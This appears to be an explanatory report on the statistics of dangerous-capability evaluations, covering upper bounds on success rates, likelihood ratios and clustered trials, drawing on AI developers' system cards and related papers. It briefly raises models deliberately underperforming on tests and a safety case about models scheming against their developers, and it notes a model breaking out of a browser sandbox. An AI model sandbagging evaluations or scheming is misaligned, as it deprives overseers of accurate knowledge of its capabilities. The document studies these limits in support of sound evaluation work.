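# What a passed dangerous-capability evaluation licenses under different statistical philosophies

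## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what counts as a pass

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause very large harm, or help a person do it. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Most tests fall into three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, where the fear is that AI will speed up the development of better AI in a feedback loop. When a test finds no such capability, the developer often cites the result as a reason to release the model. The strength of that reason depends on the quality of the test and on one's view of what statistical inference is for, which statisticians have disagreed about since at least the 1930s.

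Dangerous-capability evaluations measure a model's abilities rather than its inclinations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, distinguishes the two by noting that an obedient model can help a malicious user do damage, while a model that breaks its instructions can still be unable to do much harm.

Developers define beforehand how much ability is too much. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published alongside that model. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to new kinds of weapon. For AI research,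 Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, or a model that could replace its research staff. OpenAI calls its top level in cybersecurity Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

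Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations, and outsiders ran the rest, including METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a cyber range (a mock network for practice attacks). Outsiders sometimes examine the company as well as the model. In October 2026, METR made its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The developer still decides whether the model passes. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

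### The forms of test

Dangerous-capability evaluations take four main forms. In April 2026, Anthropic reported all four for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a threshold for each.

A question set is an exam. One of Anthropic's consists of virology questions that include images. Human experts average 0.221 on it, which Anthropic used as the bar, and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. In an agent task, the model uses tools to work through a long job by itself. Two such tasks cover the design of a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. The bar for these was 0.80, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94.

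In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. More than a dozen tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview and then rated it from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. Anthropic would have seen a serious sign of CB-2 if a third of the experts, and at least three, had given a 4. No expert did, and the median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time.

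The last form is a trial with human participants, which measures what a person and a model can do together. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The bar was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the twelve participants who had Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. In another trial, ten biologists, none with a weapons background, had up to 16 hours each to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help. A single plan could meet the bar if graders found it both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models, but no plan met it.

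The same model met the threshold on the exam and the agent tasks but not on any test where people had to produce something with its help. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to it and judged that it had not reached CB-2, and neither decision rested on a single test.

### From a threat to a release decision

A result like that of the ten biologists comes from a chain of steps. The first is to specify a threat, in this case that a trained team without weapons experience uses the model to design a new agent. Someone then turns the threat into a task that is safe and short enough to run, here writing a plan. Graders score the plans, and the developer compares the scores with a threshold to help decide on release and safeguards. Each step is an inference that can go wrong even if the others hold.

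CSIS treats a skill as a dangerous capability when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor's path to a particular harm. A test therefore has to name the actor, the harm and the constraint, and the choice of constraint can decide the result. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. A developer that tested protocol writing would have found that AI helps an attacker, but would have reported finding no help if it had tested lab work instead.

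Evaluation scores can be hard to interpret, and thresholds can be hard to justify. The computer scientist David Duvenaud worked on dangerous-capability evaluations with a team at Anthropic. His *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024) explains why a narrow task can be trivial or impossible depending on its setup. Misleading a novice who doesn't much care about the answer is easy, misleading an expert is very hard, and nobody knows which of the two a real attack would have to get past. His team also tried to set thresholds on combinations of skills, such as a certain level of hacking together with certain levels of planning and social engineering, but could not defend them.

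Sometimes the threshold is hard to find. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that graders had so far scored no team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility in one of its biology exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what number would have changed the verdict. The question is fair, because a low score can show that the model fell below a threshold only if there was one.

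The final step, the decision, can change the terms of a release rather than simply allow or block it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, but it still planned to release the model with stronger safeguards and with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a limited group.

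### The word "pass"

In this report, a pass is an evaluation result in which the dangerous capability was not found at the level set in advance, because the model failed at the tasks. Some writers use the word in the opposite sense, as is usual with benchmarks, where a model passes a test by solving it. In their usage, a model that passes a bioweapons test is a model to worry about.

Anthropic used to call a test that could deliver such a result a "rule-out" evaluation. One example was its suite of automated research tasks, which called for skills that a model would probably need before it could seriously speed up AI research. A model that failed them was presumably not there yet. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on every task, and Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave any evidence that a model was below the danger level. Success on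 these tasks does not show that a model can transform AI research either.

Many results are neither a pass nor proof of danger. One example is OpenAI's finding of "cannot rule out" for Astra in early August. Developers handle such results differently from case to case, and OpenAI has sometimes chosen caution. It gave its ChatGPT agent the safeguards for High capability in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

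### Why a failure shows less than a success

Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the host machine. A success like this proves that the model has the capability, and we don't need a theory of testing to conclude that.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test did not bring the ability out. The prompts may have been poor, the model may have lacked tools or time, or it may have underperformed on purpose. As Duvenaud points out, it would be frightening if a model guessed your password just by looking at you, but you learn very little about its dangers from the fact that it can't.

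*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) generalises this asymmetry, arguing that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do at least that much. To set an upper bound, testers would have to know that they had drawn the best possible performance out of the model, and there is no principled way to know this. A model that fails a test may pass it later with more training, fine-tuning or better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work). A model that has only some of the component skills may also pick up the missing ones from material it reads during the task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

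Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding (the software around the model), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that newer ones, which developers train to work as agents, may depend less on scaffolding. But scaffolding still made a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Anthropic research task in which a model has to speed up a kernel, a core routine in AI software. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 fell just short of that with the standard scaffold, at 190-fold, and reached 427-fold with an experimental one.

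How much does the argument prove? It bites hardest on risks from a model that acts on its own, since such a model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. With misuse there is more room. Testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. (Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers meet even this standard today.)

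Counting trials can still support a more modest upper bound, that this model, with these prompts and tools, succeeds at tasks of this kind less than a certain fraction of the time. Barnett and Thiergart accept this when they allow statistical predictions about further questions from the same set. They deny that such a bound carries over to other tools, users and tasks, but release decisions depend on it doing so.

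### Different questions about the same pass

Even the modest claim raises a difficulty, because people want different things from it. The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions we can ask about any data: when they count as evidence for a hypothesis, what we should believe, and what we should do. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, uses these questions to clarify the aims of the rival schools of statistics.

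A pass is evidence that a model is tolerable rather than dangerous to the extent that a tolerable model would be more likely to pass. Likelihoodists such as Royall study this comparison and try to exclude prior opinions from it.

Bayesians ask how confident a person should be, after the pass, that the model lacks the capability. The answer depends on how confident that person was beforehand, so two people can agree on the strength of the evidence and still end up with very different levels of confidence.

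Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or test it further. That decision also depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one, which may be far from equal. A company that is nearly sure its model is harmless may still be wise to wait if the harm would be large enough should it be wrong.

One should also ask how often the procedure would pass dangerous models and stop harmless ones if many of each went through it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson based their 1933 theory of testing on such long-run error rates. They intended it as a guide to action, so in Royall's scheme it belongs with the question of what to do. The philosopher Deborah Mayo instead uses error rates to judge how well a particular result has tested a particular claim.

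These questions are easy to confuse. A procedure may seldom pass a dangerous model, but if nearly every model of a certain kind is dangerous, a person may still have good reason to think that one that passed is dangerous.

### The running example

One simple case illustrates all of these questions. A developer uses a stated procedure to give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and the model never succeeds. Each attempt is a trial, and a set of trials with no successes is a clean record. The success rate is the probability that the model succeeds on one trial under that procedure. Before the test, the developer decided that a rate of 5% or more is dangerous, a rate of 1% or less is tolerable, and a rate in between is neither.

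A danger line at a 5% success rate is less strict than it may look, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying. Repeated attempts took GPT-4 Turbo from 71% to 100%.

A smaller version has 20 trials, again with no success. A model whose success rate is exactly 5% would succeed five times in 100 trials on average but only once in 20, so it could easily have no successes in 20 trials by chance.

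Real evaluations are messier than this example. In the tests of Mythos Preview, the closest result to a clean record is the trial in which none of ten plans met the bar. Ten is a small sample, and each person took up to 16 hours. Graders also award partial scores, whereas the example allows only success or failure. Two trials may not be independent if the same expert judges both. Much of the final verdict does not depend on counting trials. Anthropic acknowledges that it relies increasingly on subjective assessment to judge capability, now that its models have outgrown many of the tests with objective scores. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly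 because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

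## What the trial counts alone establish

Suppose that every trial in the running example has the same success rate, p, and that the outcome of one trial has no influence on any other. The model then fails a single trial with probability 1 − p and all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. This formula comes from the binomial model, the standard description of repeated yes-or-no trials. Likelihoodists, error statisticians and Bayesians all accept the formula but disagree about how to use it.

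A model that succeeds at the dangerous rate of 5% has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of no successes in 100 trials. At the tolerable rate of 1%, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so even a tolerable model will usually succeed at least once. In 20 trials, the chance of no successes is 36% for the dangerous model and 82% for the tolerable one. The evidential reading uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same number of trials.

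### The upper bound

Strictly speaking, a clean record rules out only a success rate of 100%, because a model with any lower rate could fail every time by chance. But the higher the rate, the more of a fluke the record would be. The usual practice is to pick a cut-off, normally 5%, and exclude every rate at which a clean record would be less probable than that. The upper bound is the rate that sits exactly at the cut-off:

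(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 0 successes in 100 trials the bound is 2.95%. For 0 in 20 it is 13.9%.

Statisticians call 2.95% a 95% upper bound because a developer who always calculated the bound this way would place it at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular model's true rate is below 2.95% also depends on what we thought before the test, so it need not be 95%.

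The developer can exclude the dangerous rate of 5% with 100 clean trials, but not with 20. Neither test shows that the model is tolerable, because both results are compatible with a rate of, for example, 2.5%, which is above the 1% line. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) rearrange the formula to plan small medical trials by choosing the rate to exclude and solving for the number of patients. In the running example, their method requires 59 clean trials to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

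Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in the 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule gives 3% for 100 trials and 15% for 20 trials, though the 15% is slightly too high.

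Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. They add that a high bound from a small series doesn't mean the operation is riskier there. Likewise, the 13.9% bound is high because there were only 20 trials, and it isn't an estimate of the model's success rate.

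Whether an upper limit is low enough depends on the tolerance chosen beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, includes a check for false signals in a control arm. None appeared in 20 components, and the upper limit was 0.1391, the same 13.9% as in our small test. This was below the protocol's preset tolerance of 0.20, so the verdict was "safety confirmed". With a tolerance of 0.05, the same result would not have confirmed safety.

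### Error bars when the count is zero

Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula for uncertainty, which fails when the model has no successes. The standard error of an observed success rate r over n trials is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. If r is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if 20 failures in 20 trials proved that the model can never succeed.

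In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this happening on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result about averages of large samples that justifies the formula. They also simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For single pass-or-fail rates, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927.

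Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chooses the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate, after simulating samples of 15 to 100. He warns strongly against the bootstrap at these sizes. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, and if those are all zeros, it can only draw more zeros. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

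For a clean record, though, the exact bound is the safer choice. Wilson's method does well on average over all possible success rates, but a release decision after a clean record concerns only one end of the scale. For 0 of 100, Wilson's one-sided upper bound is 2.6%, and a model with that success rate would produce a clean record about 7% of the time. At the exact bound, that chance is 5%, and the formula is no harder to calculate. Some tools report 3.6% for the same data because they compute a two-sided exact interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Either exact bound is fine if the developer names the method and chose it before seeing the result.

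### Repeated use

One hundred trials without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to roughly 3%, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 50 attempts, this probability is 78% at a 3% success rate and 39.5% even at the tolerable rate of 1%.

By construction, a model whose success rate equals the upper bound fails n times in a row with probability 5%. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would therefore succeed at least once against such a model with probability 95%, whether n is 20 or 20,000. To rule out success over many attempts, a developer has to run far more trials than the attacker will make attempts.

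The 78% assumes that every attempt has the same 3% chance. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead lets each task have its own success rate and averages the chance of at least one success over the tasks. Suppose the model always succeeds at 3% of tasks and never succeeds at the rest. Its average rate is still 3%, but an attacker who needs one particular task done gains nothing from trying 50 times. Real models presumably fall between the two cases. An attacker who tries 50 different tasks and needs only one to succeed again has a 78% chance.

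A publicly released model receives far more queries than any test can include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. For requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they tried to close this gap by measuring how probable a harmful answer to each query was, not just whether the model gave one. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

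This improves on counting, which can't distinguish a hundred near-misses from a hundred hopeless failures. But the forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts. Most of the experiments also used a stand-in for useful help, such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

### What counts as one trial

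A report can easily use the wrong value for n in the formula. Suppose an expert spends a day trying to get dangerous help from a model, sending a hundred prompts and basing each on the last answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts this as one trial. The prompts are neither independent nor alike, and if the expert's general approach is wrong, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

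The upper bound depends heavily on what we count as a trial. It is 2.95% if we count prompts and see 0 successes in 100, but 95% if we count campaigns and see 0 in 1. Ten failed campaigns lower it to 26%. The same bound applies to the ten biologists who tried to write a weapons plan with Claude Mythos Preview, if their efforts were independent.

But these rates describe different things, so a danger line for one unit can't simply be applied to another. A model that gives useful help on 5% of separate prompts might give it in nearly every day-long campaign. If the expert's hundred prompts had been independent, such a model would have helped her at least once with probability 99.4%. A developer that tests with campaigns should therefore decide how often a campaign may succeed, and may well choose a rate other than 5%. Kaur adds that a few campaigns can be more informative than thousands of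 fixed prompts if they nearly always succeed against dangerous models and rarely against acceptable ones.

Conclusions from a trial count can depend heavily on the unit counted. In 2023, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and reported that for four of them the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal. From four in 328, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the relevant rate for deployment is the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the published numbers.

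### Several runs of the same task

A hundred trials also provide less evidence when the testers repeat the same tasks. Suppose the developer runs each of ten tasks ten times. If the model lacks knowledge that a task requires, it will probably fail all ten runs, and the last nine add little evidence. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the runs of one task are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome.

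The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 trials carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Putting 53 into the formula for the upper bound gives about 5.5%, so even a fairly mild correlation raises the bound above the danger line, although the model never succeeded.

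This correction is only an approximation. The design effect describes how much clustering inflates the variance of an average, but the upper bound depends on the probability of getting no successes. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and advises against computing an exact bound from the reduced number, which usually isn't a whole number.

The better alternative is the beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and treats the runs of a task as independent once that rate is fixed. If the average rate is p and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1, the probability that the AI fails all ten runs of one task is the product of (9(1 − p) + i)/(9 + i) for i from 0 to 9. The probability that it fails every run of all ten tasks is that product raised to the tenth power.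 Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 4.2%.

The two methods therefore put the same clean record on opposite sides of the danger line. The beta-binomial answer deserves more weight because it uses the probability of a clean record directly, though it assumes a particular shape for the spread of task difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with clustered questions and found that a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial was the only method they tried whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. This provides some support for the beta-binomial, but the simulated data came from a beta-binomial model, which gave that method an advantage.

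Both answers depend on the correlation, which can't be estimated from a clean record. If every run of every task fails, the results don't show whether some tasks are easier than others. Tironi and colleagues predicted success over 60 attempts quite accurately from five runs per task when they had 3,600 questions and many successes. With 30 questions, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. A developer with ten tasks and no successes has to estimate the correlation from other data, perhaps from easier tasks of the same kind or from a more capable model.

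Existing measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.1 is optimistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that require tools. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions. It answered only 6.6% of these correctly, so this result is the closest match to a model that nearly always fails. At 0.304, the bound for ten tasks run ten times is about 7% under the beta-binomial model and nearly 11% with the design effect, both above the danger line. These are older models answering harmless questions, so the figure may not carry over to weapons tasks, but a developer that assumes 0.1 should explain why.

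Mustahsan and his co-authors welcome a high correlation because it means that an agent behaves consistently. It is a drawback for someone counting failures, because the first run of a task then provides most of the information that repeated runs could. Their advice to spend a fixed budget on more tasks and fewer runs of each is useful for either purpose. In their example, in which tasks differ a good deal in difficulty, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. In the running example, the best design is 100 separate tasks with one run each, which removes the clustering unless the tasks are themselves variations on a few templates.

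Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Under the design-effect formula, one task never gives more information than 1/ρ independent trials, however often the testers repeat it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same problem in grading. When a language model rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A developer that has an AI grader check each failure ten times therefore gets less information than two independent checks would give.

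If the developer's claim covers only the average success rate on these ten tasks, the tasks are fixed, the runs are independent, and the bound of 2.95% needs no correction. The bound does need correcting if the claim extends to other tasks of the same kind. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguished the two cases as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in guidance from February 2026, which *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises. A release decision nearly always needs a claim about generalized accuracy, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the developer's ten tasks.

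### How far existing test suites reach

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports that public safety datasets typically hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers use as few as 40 of them. If a model gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 7.2% with 40 prompts and 0.6% with 500.

Kaur audited eight such suites to see what a clean record on each could establish. For each suite, Kaur assumed a harm rate and used the formula from the start of this section to calculate how often a model with that rate would produce no harmful output across the suite's prompts. The table shows the results for three of the suites, with the upper bound on the harm rate that a clean record would give.

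| Suite and number of prompts | Clean record if the rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.2% |
| AdvBench, 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench, 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

AdvBench is an adequate test for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a model would have a clean record on AdvBench more often than not. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

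Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a bound for one. Kaur also simulated how often each suite would detect a drop in harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. The chance of detecting it ranged from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer may therefore be able to show that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but not that the model is safer than the last one.

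Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model wrongly refuses them. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, and the 2,100 questions are a subset of its Chinese version. Only suites such as AdvBench and HarmBench are designed to elicit harmful answers. Kaur also assumes the harm rates, taking them from sparse published estimates and applying the same ones to every suite, so the audit is about sample sizes and doesn't rank the tests by quality. The audit also treats prompts as independent. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

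None of the eight is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that knows how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to explain it would get a clean record on AdvBench. The same arithmetic applies to capability tests, but their trials take much longer, so it is harder to run enough of them. A developer can send 3,000 prompts in an afternoon, while excluding a success rate of 0.1% with sessions like those of the ten biologists, at up to 16 hours each, could take 48,000 hours of expert work.

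## The evidential reading: how far a pass favours absence

On the evidential account, we weigh a clean record by comparing how probable it is at two success rates. This applies the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965. A result is evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is.

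In the running example, 0 successes in 100 trials has a probability of 37% at the tolerable rate and 0.6% at the dangerous rate, so the result favours the tolerable rate by about 62 to 1. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1. Each failed trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so 80 more failed trials make it about 27 times as large.

### Evidence apart from belief and action

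Royall defended the law of likelihood as an answer to only one of his three questions, how to interpret data as evidence. He left what to believe to Bayesian methods, and how to act to methods based on long-run error rates and losses.

A medical example shows why Royall wanted to keep evidence separate from belief. A patient who tests positive for a rare disease can still probably be healthy, because so few people have the disease and some healthy people test positive. The result is still evidence of disease, but too weak to outweigh the disease's rarity. Royall called reading it as evidence of health "simply and unequivocally wrong", in a passage that Mayo quotes in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*. Similarly, a clean record is evidence for the tolerable rate over the dangerous one, even for someone who still thinks, on other grounds, that the model is dangerous.

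Bayesians also use the likelihood ratio, since it is the factor by which the result changes their odds. But the ratio alone doesn't determine what to believe. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger, commenting on Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), holds that likelihoods alone can't supply a good rule for what to accept. Royall himself denied that data can be evidence for or against a single hypothesis. On his view, a developer who writes that a pass is evidence that a model is tolerable also needs to name the hypothesis this is being compared with.

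### Benchmarks and misleading evidence

Royall offered two benchmarks, 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. They come from a thought experiment about an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. We draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. The ratio of 62 from 100 trials is equivalent to almost six white balls in a row, and the ratio of 2.3 from 20 trials to little more than one. In the running example, a clean record reaches 8 after 51 trials and 32 after 85.

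Strong evidence can favour the wrong hypothesis. A model with the dangerous rate will occasionally fail 100 times in a row, and a developer who then reports 62 to 1 for the tolerable rate has calculated correctly. Royall called this misleading evidence and emphasised that it can't happen often. If B is true, the probability of a result that favours A over B by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. This is because each such result is, by definition, at most 1/k times as probable under B as under A. Their total probability under A can't be more than 1, so under B it can't be more than 1/k.

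The actual probabilities are often well below this limit. If the dangerous rate is the true one, the ratio favours the tolerable rate by at least 8 only when the model succeeds at most once in 100 trials. This happens 3.7% of the time, against a limit of 12.5%. For the ratio to reach 32, the model has to fail every trial, which happens 0.6% of the time, against a limit of 3.1%. If the tolerable rate is the true one, the ratio favours the dangerous rate by a factor of at least 8 when the model succeeds four or more times, which happens 1.8% of the time.

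*Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a lower maximum for large samples, about 2% for a ratio of 8. The 3.7% is higher because the large-sample approximation works poorly when successes are so rare. The limit of 1/k holds at any sample size, and even if a developer checks the ratio after every trial.

Weak evidence is more common than misleading evidence. Two or three successes in 100 trials give a likelihood ratio of less than 8 in either direction. This happens about 25% of the time at the tolerable rate and 22% of the time at the dangerous one.

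Likelihoodists use all these probabilities to plan a test and then put them aside. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) sets out their position that, once the result is in, the likelihood ratio contains all the relevant evidence about the two hypotheses.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. This can be correct even if the tests provide a good deal of evidence that the capability is absent. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is less careful, because if it were literally true, no pass would count as evidence at all.

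The philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to show that the slogan is literally false, and Strevens (2008) restates the argument in *Objective Evidence and Absence*. If a dangerous model is more likely than a tolerable one to succeed at least once, it must be less likely to fail every time. So anyone who treats at least one success as evidence of danger must also treat a clean record as evidence against it.

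Sober's example was a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species have a common ancestor, so a failed search must count against it, though perhaps very little, because most animals leave no fossils and most fossils are never dug up. Sober therefore read the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. That is a fair description of 0 in 20 but not of 0 in 100, where a model with the dangerous rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

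Strevens notes that statisticians wear the slogan on T-shirts, and he doubts that they mean something that contradicts it. He suggests that they are talking about objective evidence, whose strength people can agree on. How far an empty-handed expedition counts against an intermediate form depends on the probability of missing it if it did exist. That probability depends on how the animal lived, how its remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists have no agreed probabilities for these. They can agree on the strength of a find, because nobody can find a fossil of a form that never existed. The likelihood ratio is then overwhelming, whatever probability anyone assigns to finding a fossil of a form that did exist.

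Strevens admits that, on this interpretation, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence unless the searchers had looked everywhere. He calls this a rather extreme doctrine and presents himself as interpreting the slogan rather than defending it.

His distinction is still useful for evaluations. If a developer makes a claim about the success rate under the stated procedure, the probability of missing a given rate is not in dispute. With independent trials and a constant rate of 5%, the probability of seeing no successes in 100 trials is 0.6%. If the developer claims instead that the model lacks the capability, the probability of missing a capability that is present depends on how well the test elicits it, and nobody has an agreed figure for that. The slogan is therefore wrong about the rate but, on Strevens's reading, close to right about the capability.

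Outside reviewers faced this problem with a safety case from Google DeepMind, a structured argument that its models could not scheme, or pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends weighing such evidence using confirmation theory, which includes measures like the likelihood ratio. But the reviewers reported no ratios in their main text, partly because the likelihoods were "highly subjective" and partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they judged in words that the tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) gave moderate confirmation only of the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the behaviours those tests measure. This is better than an invented number, but a reader can't compare "moderate" with a benchmark likelihood ratio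 of 8.

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, a study of paleogeology, defends arguing from absence on different grounds. Scientists who study the deep past appeal to absence even when they had little chance of finding anything. Brewer thinks they are right to do so, because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses on which the main one depends. A clean record of 20 trials could be useful in this way if it led the developer to check whether the prompts were any good, but that would be a reason to keep testing and not much of a reason to release the model.

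### Rare harms

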